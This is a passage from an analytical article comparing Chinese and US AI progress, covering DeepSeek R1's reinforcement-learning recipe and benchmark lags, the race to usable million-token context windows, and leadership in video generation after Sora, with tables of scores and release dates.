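Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write attempt o_i, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the attempt was made. Raising ρ_i for an attempt with a positive advantage increases J, as does lowering it for an attempt with a negative one. The clip function holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once an attempt has become much more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain. This keeps one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much. D_i measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. It equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability of writing the attempt divided by the model's, and it is zero if the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The weight β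 sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

DeepSeek kept both restraints loose. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, it set ε to 10, so an attempt could become 11 times as likely before the cap took effect.

The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about as large as the first to predict, partway through an answer, how much reward the answer will earn. Training that network takes a lot of compute, and the prediction is very hard to make when the model may still change its approach 5,000 tokens later. GRPO instead uses the other attempts in the group as its baseline.

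Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16% to 78%. Its answers got steadily longer, although the reward did not take length into account. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this self-evolution, but its engineers influenced the timing by doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which both scores and answer lengths jumped. V3-Base's training data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, so reinforcement learning was probably strengthening patterns the model had already learned from human writing.

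R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and built R1 in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a conversational style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
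3. It used the result to write many answers, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning.
4. It ran a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. Only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps did it add neural networks that score answers for helpfulness and safety.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a model's reasoning is fragile early in training, so DeepSeek developed it with rules that are hard to game before introducing judges that a model can exploit.

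R1's score on the AIME mathematics test fell from R1-Zero's 78% to 59% after the first fine-tuning, then rose through the later stages to 74%, 78% and finally 80%. Its score for following instructions rose from 47% to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, it stayed below R1-Zero's 76% and finished at 72%.

DeepSeek estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. This excludes the far larger cost of training V3-Base.

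### R1's scores against o1

The comparison below uses the scores Guo and colleagues published. They took most of o1's results from OpenAI's reports because its API was hard to reach from mainland China.

| Test | What it measures | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
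| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics. R1's lead on AIME was less than a tenth of a question per 15-question exam, and both models scored so close to full marks on MATH-500 that the test can hardly separate them.

R1 could have seen versions of the 2024 questions in its training data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but it concedes that its filter cannot catch paraphrased questions. It therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. R1 still did well, solving 11.3 of the 15 questions on average, compared with 12.0 for o1.

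The gap is larger on broader tests. R1's ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 data is 139.72, four points above o1-preview and three below o1. DeepSeek's updated R1, released in May 2025, 162 days after o1's API release, came within a point of o1. Epoch AI finds that o1 led the index for a little over three months, the second-longest run after GPT-4's, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it.

### The wait for a match to o3

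Chinese labs took much longer to match OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3. The first to do so was Moonshot, which released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 with an ECI of 148.22, 1.2 points above o3's. That was 286 days after o3's release in April 2025 and 403 days after OpenAI announced it. The 90% intervals around the two scores overlap, so a later version of the index could still change the date of the match.

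The table applies the same strict test to other US reasoning models, using the September 2026 scores. A Chinese model counts only if it scores higher, so some lags are longer than under Epoch's one-point rule.

| US model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher ECI | Released | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 220 |
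| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 243 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 182 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 161 |

The lag more than doubled between o1-preview and o3, then shortened again, but it hasn't returned to 130 days. It came close once, with Kimi K3, whose score of 157.33 also puts it above the standard version of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 133 days earlier. OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-5.4 Pro, on the same day as the standard one, and no Chinese model had passed it by 1 September.

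Developers' own descriptions of their models are more flattering. DeepSeek described its V3.2, from December 2025, as having "GPT-5 level performance", according to the United Nations University article *Inside DeepSeek's End-of-Year AI Breakthrough*. GPT-5 had been released 116 days earlier. On ECI, V3.2 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5.

### ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath

Chinese reasoning models do worst on tests that are hard to practice for, such as ARC-AGI-2. Each of its puzzles shows a few colored grids before and after an unstated rule has changed them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In March 2026 Chinese models still scored 12% or less on ARC-AGI-2. A month later, V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's tests. CAISI's different scoring may explain some of that jump, but it is too big for scoring alone to explain.

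FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites Epoch AI's result of about 39% for Kimi K3 on Tier 4, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic score close to 90%. At those scores, the best US models have about 14 times K3's odds of solving a given problem. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions, but that would not explain why Anthropic's models do about as well.

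Eighteen months after R1 matched o1 on contest problems, the strongest Chinese model was far behind on research-level ones. A lab can train on thousands of old contest problems with known answers, but there are very few problems like those in Tier 4.

### An easy recipe or a narrow match

There are two common explanations for how quickly R1 followed o1. One is that the recipe was easy to rediscover once OpenAI had shown that it worked. The other is that R1 matched only a narrow part of what o1 could do.

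There is strong evidence that reasoning models are easy to train. DeepSeek's rewards are simple rules, it already had the algorithm, and the final training cost less than $300,000. Three Chinese companies produced reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. The method also works on other companies' models. Guo and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47% on AIME 2024, close to the 50% scored by Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

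It seems likely that DeepSeek was already working toward a model like o1 and learned from OpenAI's announcement which experiments to scale up. It had been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared, and building R1-Lite from scratch in 69 days would have been remarkably quick. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is true, an independent effort would have taken longer than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1.

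R1 arguably matched o1 on only a narrow range of tasks, mainly those with answers that a program can check. This kind of reinforcement learning needs such answers. DeepSeek admits that it did little of this training on software engineering, because running the tests took too long, and that R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. R1 trailed o1 by 17 points on SimpleQA for a different reason, since that test mostly measures what a model remembers.

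o1-preview's advance was narrow. OpenAI's judges preferred it for math, code and data analysis but often not for other tasks, so a lab that matched it in those areas had matched most of what was new. R1 was also popular outside mathematics. On 24 January 2025, it tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the Arena ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

I think both explanations are right, for different lags. An easy recipe explains the 130 days to o1-preview, and a narrow match explains why Chinese labs needed another six months to pass o1 on a broad index. Neither explains the o3 lag well. DeepSeek's paper had been public for almost three months when OpenAI released o3, so every Chinese lab had a working recipe, yet passing o3 still took them more than nine months. The delay must have come from something the paper could not supply, such as more computing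 power, better training problems, a stronger base model or refinements that OpenAI kept to itself. The size of the base model clearly mattered, since reinforcement learning alone took the 671-billion-parameter V3-Base to 78% on AIME but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only to 47%.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned the same small model on answers that R1 had written, including the reasoning, and its score rose to 73%. Learning from a stronger model's chain of thought helped it far more than the training recipe had, which partly explains why OpenAI kept o1's chain of thought hidden.

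## Long context windows

A model's context window holds everything it can use at once, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and its own answer. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had a window of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. By February 2024 US labs had raised the record to a million tokens. Chinese companies kept up with these announcements and at times advertised longer windows than any US lab, but they took much longer to build models that could use a million tokens as well as US models did.

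### Why long inputs are expensive

Language models process text with a mechanism called attention. Each layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it blends into the current one.

The number of comparisons attention makes between tokens grows with the square of the input length, so a million tokens need 100 times as many as 100,000 tokens do. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes Alibaba's long-context models, reports that attention can take over 90% of the computing time at a million tokens. Qwen2.5-Turbo at first took 4.9 minutes to begin answering a prompt that long, but Alibaba's Qwen team cut the wait to 68 seconds by skipping most of the comparisons.

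Memory grows in proportion to length. The model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it writes a new one, so it stores them instead of recomputing them. The storage in bytes is

M = 2 × L × H × d × b × n

Storing the keys and values takes 2 × L × H × d × b × n bytes. The 2 counts the key and the value, L is the number of layers, and n is the number of tokens. Attention runs several sets of comparisons, called heads, in parallel. H is the number of heads with their own keys and values, d is the length of each key or value, and b is the number of bytes per number. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 328 GB, which is more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips can hold, and the model's weights need additional memory. Each additional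 user with a prompt of the same length requires another 328 GB.

Developers reduce H, the number of key-value heads, by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, as Qwen2 does to save memory (*Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). The smallest Qwen2.5-1M model has 28 query heads but only 4 key-value heads, so the keys and values for a million tokens take 57 GB instead of 401 GB. Willison (2025) reported that the model still needs at least 120 GB of GPU memory for a million tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot later reduced memory use further by replacing much of the attention with linear versions that need less memory. Google passed some of the cost of long prompts on to customers. In May 2024 it charged $3.50 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and $7 for longer ones.

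### How labs stretched the window

Long inputs also put tokens farther apart than they ever were in training. Most recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. A model trained on 32,000-token texts has never compared two tokens 500,000 positions apart, and its accuracy drops when it has to.

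One fix is to rescale the positions. Position interpolation, which Meta researchers published in June 2023, lets a model trained on 4,000 tokens read 32,000 by dividing every position by eight. Dual Chunk Attention, from February 2024, cuts the input into chunks and renumbers the positions so that no distance exceeds those in training. Another method, YaRN, also sharpens the model's focus, because attention spreads too thinly over very long inputs. It divides each match score by a temperature t, where

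√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

and s is the input length divided by the training length. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-1M models on texts of up to 262,144 tokens and runs them on a million, so s is about 4 and each score is multiplied by about 1.3.

Rescaling works much better if the model has also trained on long texts. Yang and colleagues lengthened the training texts of a 14-billion-parameter model in stages and tested it after each one. On test inputs of 128,000 tokens, it scored 38% after training on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, 56% after 65,536, 84% after 131,072 and 88% after 262,144. Alibaba also added artificial exercises, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order, because ordinary long documents were not enough. A model can usually predict the next word in them from the last few paragraphs.

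Training on texts this long means splitting each one across many chips. In Ring Attention, published in October 2023, each chip holds one stretch of the text, and the chips pass their keys and values around a ring so that every stretch can attend to every other. Microsoft's DeepSpeed Ulysses, published a month earlier, has each chip compute a few attention heads over the whole text.

Few of these methods were public when Anthropic offered a 100,000-token window in May 2023, and Anthropic did not explain how it had built it. RoPE was public, as was FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing the full table of scores, but position interpolation, YaRN and Ring Attention came later. By the time Google showed a million-token window in February 2024, nearly all of the methods had been published, and Chinese labs were using the same ideas. Huanqiu's *百川智能发布Baichuan2-192K大模型* (2023)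 reports that the Beijing start-up Baichuan stretched its window by interpolating between positions and splitting texts across chips.

### The announcements, converted to tokens

Chinese companies advertised their context windows in Chinese characters, and the number of characters per token differs by model. Wikipedia's *Kimi (chatbot)* lists the first Kimi's window as 128,000 tokens. It was advertised as 200,000 characters, which works out to about 1.6 characters per token. Qwen equates a million tokens with 1.5 million characters, and Baichuan's figures work out to 1.8 characters per token.

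US models of the time broke Chinese text into smaller pieces than Chinese models did. Huanqiu reports that the 100,000-token window of Anthropic's Claude 2 held only about 80,000 Chinese characters in practice. Baichuan said its own window held 350,000 characters, 4.4 times as many. That comparison is fair for someone summarizing a Chinese novel, but Baichuan's window was only 1.9 times as long in tokens, the unit used in the memory formula.

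| Date | Model | Country | Window in tokens | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | Claude | US | 100,000 | API customers |
| 9 Oct 2023 | Kimi Chat | China | 128,000 (200,000 characters) | Closed test, then the public from 16 November |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Baichuan2-192K | China | 192,000 (350,000 characters) | Closed test for partners |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | US | 128,000 | All paying developers |
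| 21 Nov 2023 | Claude 2.1 | US | 200,000 | API customers and Pro subscribers |
| 15 Feb 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | US | 1 million | Selected customers, then open preview from 14 May |
| 18 Mar 2024 | Kimi | China | 1.1 to 1.3 million (2 million characters) | Closed test |
| June 2024 | GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M | China | 1 million | Anyone (weights) |
| 27 June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | US | 2 million | All developers |
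| Nov 2024 | Qwen2.5-Turbo | China | 1 million | API customers |
| Jan 2025 | MiniMax-01 | China | 4 million (trained on up to 1 million) | Anyone (weights) |
| 26 Jan 2025 | Qwen2.5-1M | China | 1 million | Anyone (weights) |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | China | 1 million | Anyone (weights) |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | 1 million | App and API users |

In the fall of 2023, Chinese labs led mostly in closed tests. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced a 100,000-token window that API customers could use the same day. Kimi Chat passed that length 151 days later but opened to the public only 189 days after Anthropic's announcement, ten days after OpenAI began selling a window as long as Kimi's. Baichuan2-192K had the longest window anyone had announced, but only selected partners in fields such as law, media and finance could use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude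 2.1* (2023) announced a longer one 22 days later, which paying customers could use at once. 01.AI was an exception because it published the weights of a 200,000-token version of Yi-34B that November.

Google's million-token window also began as a limited trial. Google first offered it to a small group of developers and companies and kept 128,000 tokens as the standard (Pichai and Hassabis, *Our next-generation model*). Three months later, it opened the window to developers in more than 200 countries (Velloso and Woodward, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*). Kimi's 2-million-character window came 32 days after Google's first announcement and was still at "the beta testing stage" on 22 March, according to China Daily.

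Kimi's announcement attracted a lot of attention in China. In *Kimi爆火,中国大模型何时商业落地?*, an article in the newspaper Global Times, Chen, Yang and Ma wrote that Chinese models generally handled longer texts than the top foreign ones. They compared Kimi with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 but left out Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced six weeks earlier.

The same article reports that Alibaba opened a feature for documents of up to 10 million characters on 22 March, and that the security company 360 began testing one for 5 million the next day. The models almost certainly did not have context windows that long. Ten million characters are about 6.7 million tokens, which would take 2.2 terabytes of memory per user in the 80-layer example above, and Alibaba's Qwen team did not extend Qwen2.5-Turbo from 128,000 tokens to a million until that November. Alibaba's feature probably read files in pieces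 or searched them for relevant passages. A Moonshot employee told the newspaper that window lengths are easy to fake.

Moonshot's later flagships did not keep the trial's context length. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the model card for its April 2026 flagship, lists a context length of 256,000 tokens. Moonshot's main model reached a million tokens with Kimi K3 in July 2026, 28 months after the closed test.

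### How much of the window works

The best-known test of long context is needle in a haystack, which the developer Greg Kamradt popularized in 2023. The tester hides one sentence in a long text, asks the model about it, and repeats this with different positions and text lengths. DailyAI reports that Claude 2.1 did worse as the text grew longer and when the sentence was near the middle. Within months the test was nearly useless for comparing models. Pichai and Hassabis reported 99% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at up to a million tokens, and KrASIA's *Baichuan says its new API can greatly reduce the cost of customizing* repeats Baichuan's claim of 100% within its 192,000-token window. Qwen reported 100% at a million tokens on an even simpler version, in which the model has to find a hidden number.

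*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder. Its 13 tasks include finding several needles among decoys, listing the most common words in a text, answering questions with irrelevant documents mixed in, and following chains of variables. In the variable task, statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered through the text, and the model must name every variable that equals 12345. *RULER* tested models on 500 examples of each task at each length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

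Hsieh and colleagues also defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which it still scores above 85.6%, the small Llama 2 model's score at 4,000 tokens. The table uses their results. For Qwen2.5-Turbo, I applied the same threshold to the scores in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Country | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
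| Gemini 1.5 Pro | US | 1 million | Over 128,000 | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | China | 1 million | 64,000 | 84.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | China | 1 million | 64,000 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 | US | 128,000 | 64,000 | 81.2% |
| Yi-34B | China | 200,000 | 32,000 | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 128,000 | 32,000 | 53.7% |

GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Z.ai, beat GPT-4 at 128,000 tokens, although GPT-4 was ahead at every shorter length. Neither GLM-4-9B nor Qwen2.5-Turbo came close to Gemini. Yi-34B could accept long prompts but handled them poorly. On the common-words task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. The US start-up Gradient also overstated its model's window. It had extended Llama 3 to a million tokens, but that version was effective only up to 16,000.

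RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues concede that they could not check whether scores carry over to real documents. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses realistic material. Its 503 multiple-choice questions cover reports, code, long conversations and tables, with texts from 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts given 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and OpenAI's o1-preview got 57.7%.

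### MiniMax-01 against Gemini 1.5 Pro

The best evidence that a Chinese lab has matched US models at a million tokens comes from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), extends RULER to that length and compares the company's open-weight model with the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. MiniMax's model scored 94.7% to Gemini's 91.7% at 128,000 tokens, and 91.0% to 85.0% at a million.

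MiniMax ran these tests itself, and its score for Gemini at 128,000 tokens is almost three points lower than the one Hsieh and colleagues got with an earlier version of Gemini. By their score, the two models were level at that length. MiniMax's lead at a million tokens is larger, so I think its model likely matched Gemini there, but both scores come from MiniMax.

On LongBench v2, MiniMax's model scored 56.5%, compared with 51.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 46.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark has only 503 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about four points. MiniMax's model was level with o1-preview and clearly ahead of Claude, but its lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. That lead was about four points on texts of more than 128,000 words, which are too long for GPT-4o's window.

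MiniMax also ran a translation test that Google had used to demonstrate Gemini 1.5. The model gets a grammar book and 375 example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and has to translate into and out of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the better translations in both directions, but MiniMax ranks its own model first, based on each model's improvement over its score without the book. Translating into Kalamang, MiniMax's model went from 6.0 to 51.6 with the full book, and Gemini went from 16.8 to 57.9. MiniMax suspects that Gemini started higher because it had seen some Kalamang in training.

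Gemini's performance at its full context length was not very hard to match. *Needle Threading* (2024) tested the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on haystacks made of random, meaningless identifiers. The model found a single needle every time in short haystacks but only 31% of the time in the longest ones, far below the 99% that Google had reported for ordinary text.

### One month, or eight to eleven

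Chinese labs took about a month to match the advertised US window of a million tokens, compared with five to six months at 100,000 tokens. Moonshot's limited trial came 32 days after Google's, and the weights of GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M were published a few weeks after Google's open preview. After 2024, advertised lengths are a poor guide to who was ahead. In January 2025, MiniMax-01's window of 4 million tokens was twice Google's longest, but MiniMax had trained the model on only up to a million and extrapolated the rest. Meta's Llama 4 Scout offers 10 million tokens, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts*, which also mentions studies suggesting that models handle very long prompts badly.

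Chinese labs took 11 months to match US performance at a million tokens, counting from Google's first trial of Gemini 1.5 Pro to MiniMax-01 in January 2025, or eight months counting from Gemini's open preview. Qwen2.5-Turbo had offered a million tokens two months before MiniMax-01, but it probably didn't match Gemini at that length, because it was already ten points behind at 128,000 tokens on RULER. At 128,000 tokens, the lag in performance was seven months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GLM-4-9B. The lag for Kimi K3 can't be measured this way because Moonshot announced it without any long-document scores.

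## Image and video generation after Sora

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI posted minute-long videos made by its Sora model from written descriptions. A Chinese company showed a rival model 112 days later and let people try it half a year before OpenAI opened Sora to the public. Chinese labs have led the main video rankings for parts of 2026, but they have not led the general indexes for language models.

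### Noise, patches and the diffusion transformer

Sora and most of its rivals are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. Training starts with a real image or video x_0 and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.99 the picture has a weight of 0.995 and the noise 0.1, so the result looks grainy but clear. At 0.5 the two weights are equal, and at 0.01 almost nothing but noise remains. The network sees x_t and has to guess the noise. *TIDE* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimizes as the average squared error of that guess:

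L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖² ]

To generate an image or video, the trained network starts from pure noise, then many times over estimates the noise and removes a little of it, while the user's text guides each estimate. OpenAI trained Sora to predict the clean picture instead of the noise. The two predictions are nearly interchangeable, since either can be calculated from the other with the first equation.

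Raw video is too large to run diffusion on directly, so a separate network first compresses it into a smaller set of numbers. Diffusion runs on those numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

For years the network that guessed the noise was usually a U-Net, which shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the design behind language models. They cut the compressed image into small square patches and treated each patch as a token. The images improved as they used more computation per image, through a larger network or more patches. Their largest model scored 2.27 on a standard set of photographs, the best at the time. The score measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

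For video, each patch covers a small square of the picture and a short stretch of time. Suppose compression shrinks each frame eightfold in height and width and the clip fourfold in time, and each patch covers a two-by-two square of the result. Five seconds at 1280 × 720 and 24 frames a second then become 80 × 45 × 30 = 108,000 patches. A minute has 12 times as many patches, and if every patch attends to every other, it needs 144 times as many comparisons at each denoising step. Clip length is therefore one of the most computationally demanding features a company can advertise.

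### What OpenAI's report added

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) showed that this design keeps improving on video with more training compute, and the same clip generated at several compute levels looks clearly better at each step up. OpenAI trained on videos at their original shapes and lengths, because a version trained on square crops sometimes left the subject partly out of the frame. It also trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions for the whole training set, then used GPT to expand users' short prompts into the same style.

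OpenAI left the model's size, training data and computing budget out of the report, writing that "model and implementation details are not included in this report."

Little of Sora's architecture was new. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* notes that diffusion models for video and diffusion transformers for images already existed, and that Sora was an early combination of the two. William Peebles, who had published the diffusion transformer, worked on Sora. In China, Fan Bao, Jun Zhu and colleagues had published a similar design, U-ViT, which *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes as comparable in performance. *Vidu* (2024), the paper on the first Chinese model to come near Sora, builds on work by some of the same people. OpenAI mainly showed them, in February 2024, that the approach would work at a large enough scale.

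### Kling: 112 days behind, or 186 days ahead

In late March 2024, ByteDance's Dreamina showed a model that made clips of three to six seconds. A month later, the Beijing start-up Shengshu and Tsinghua University showed Vidu, which made 16-second clips, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *China's Kuaishou Looks to Cash In on AI-Powered Video Generation* (2024). On 6 June, Kling was introduced by Kuaishou, a short-video company and the main rival of TikTok's Chinese version. Kuaishou advertised high-definition clips of up to two minutes, twice the length of Sora's longest.

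| What happened | Sora | Kling | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shows the model | 15 Feb 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 112 days |
| Ordinary users can apply or subscribe | 9 Dec 2024 | 6 June 2024, in China | −186 days |
| Users abroad can sign up | 9 Dec 2024 | Late July 2024 | About −4.5 months |

Kuaishou first offered Kling through an invitation test inside Kuaiying, its video-editing app. A reporter for the newsletter China Report got in by downloading the app, registering with a Chinese phone number, joining a waitlist and filling out another form through a user group. In late July Kuaishou opened a test version to the rest of the world and began selling subscriptions in mainland China.

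Nobody could compare the two models fairly in June, because outsiders could prompt Kling but could only watch the Sora clips that OpenAI had picked. The Decoder's *Impressive Kling AI video generator now available internationally* (2024) judged from Kuaishou's own demos that Kling "could rival" Sora. The advertised clip lengths don't settle the comparison either, since Kling's web version made ten-second clips and the Sora that OpenAI released in December stopped at 20 seconds. The 112 days therefore measure how long Kuaishou took to show a similar demonstration. The negative lag is better supported, because people could use Kling six months before they could use Sora.

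By then other Chinese companies had entered the market. *EchoTorrent* (2026) dates Zhipu's Qingying to July 2024 and video tools from MiniMax and Alibaba to September. Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo in December 2024, and Alibaba published those of Wan 2.1 in February 2025. OpenAI never published Sora's weights, so there is no lag behind Sora to measure for weight releases.

Alibaba kept its later Wan 2.6 closed, and ByteDance and Kuaishou did the same with their best video models. Chinese companies seem to release weights more readily when they are behind.

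### Video with sound

Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, produced speech and sound effects together with the picture. Alibaba's Wan 2.5 had the same feature about four months later, a few days before OpenAI's Sora 2 did on 30 September. Kuaishou's Kling 2.6 and ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro followed in December.

Whether they did it as well is a question for voters. Arena and Artificial Analysis both rank video models by blind votes between two clips made from the same prompt. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that people prefer model A is

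P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces an Arena list from early 2026 that rates Sora 2 and Veo 3 with sound at 1340, Wan 2.5 at 1267, Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1257 and Kling 2.6 Pro at 1218. Alibaba's Wan 2.5 had matched Veo 3 in offering sound but not in quality, since Arena's rating formula implies that voters would choose Veo 3 about 60% of the time. Without sound, Veo 3 scored 1256, which was 84 points lower than with sound and only 11 points below Wan 2.5 with sound.

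Alibaba's Wan 2.6, from December 2025, closed that gap on one ranking. Arena (2026) listed an Alibaba model, which CodeSOTA (2026) identifies as Wan 2.6, at 1347 on 6 March. An OpenAI model scored 1342 and a Google model 1341, and these were almost certainly Sora 2 and Veo 3 with sound. All three scores are well within each other's margins of error. On this ranking, Alibaba took about seven months to match Veo 3's quality and under three to match Sora 2's.

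Voters on Artificial Analysis's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* rated Wan 2.6 less favorably. A version from about May 2026 has it at 1029, 43 points below Sora 2 Pro. The first Chinese model to reach Sora 2 Pro's score there was Shengshu's Vidu Q3 Pro, released in January 2026, roughly four months after Sora 2 Pro.

ByteDance then moved ahead with Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, which generates sound and picture in a single pass, including several shots with cuts between them. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) called it "clearly a leap ahead" based on clips spreading online, which is weak evidence, but Arena votes later supported that judgment. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that it entered Arena's text-to-video list just ahead of Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, with preliminary scores of 1460 and 1444.

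### Who has led since

The table compares the best American and Chinese text-to-video models at four dates. The scores come from *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) by LMArena (now Arena), the March 2026 list with CodeSOTA's names, Artificial Analysis, and Agentpedia's (2026) copy of Arena's June list. I calculated the last column with the formula above.

| Ranking and date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Share of votes the Chinese model would win |
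|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 12 Dec 2025 | A Google model, 1383 | An Alibaba model, 1290 | 37% |
| Arena, 6 Mar 2026 | Veo 3.1, 1381 | Wan 2.6, 1347 | 45% |
| Artificial Analysis, about May 2026 | Veo 3.1, 1094 | Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, 1211 | 66% |
| Arena, 10 June 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash, 1527 | Seedance 2.0, 1466 | 41% |

In June, Google's Gemini Omni Flash led Seedance 2.0 by enough that its much smaller vote count, 2,649 against 34,319, hardly mattered. The US took about four months to pass Seedance 2.0, about as long as Chinese labs have taken to match US advances in video.

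The lead in video generation has kept changing. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 debuted in the top three of Arena's video list in the first week of September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the end of September, the best American model on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video list was Utopai X, made by a film company. 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026) ranks it second in the world, so the first-place model was not American.

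On 5 November, Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes 15-second clips and costs 30% less than its predecessor (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). It went to the top of both of Arena's video lists. A week later, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 ranked sixth and seventh there, and Wan 3.0 ranked eighth. IT之家 reported these rankings, but its headline put Chinese models in the top five.

Artificial Analysis's rankings differed again. On 26 November, 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reported that MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis list for image-to-video, or animating a still picture. Sand.ai plans to publish the weights. If it does, an open-weight model will lead, or nearly lead, a major video ranking, unlike in text. At the start of December 2026, Google led one of the two main rankings, and a Chinese start-up had recently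 led part of the other.

### What blind votes miss

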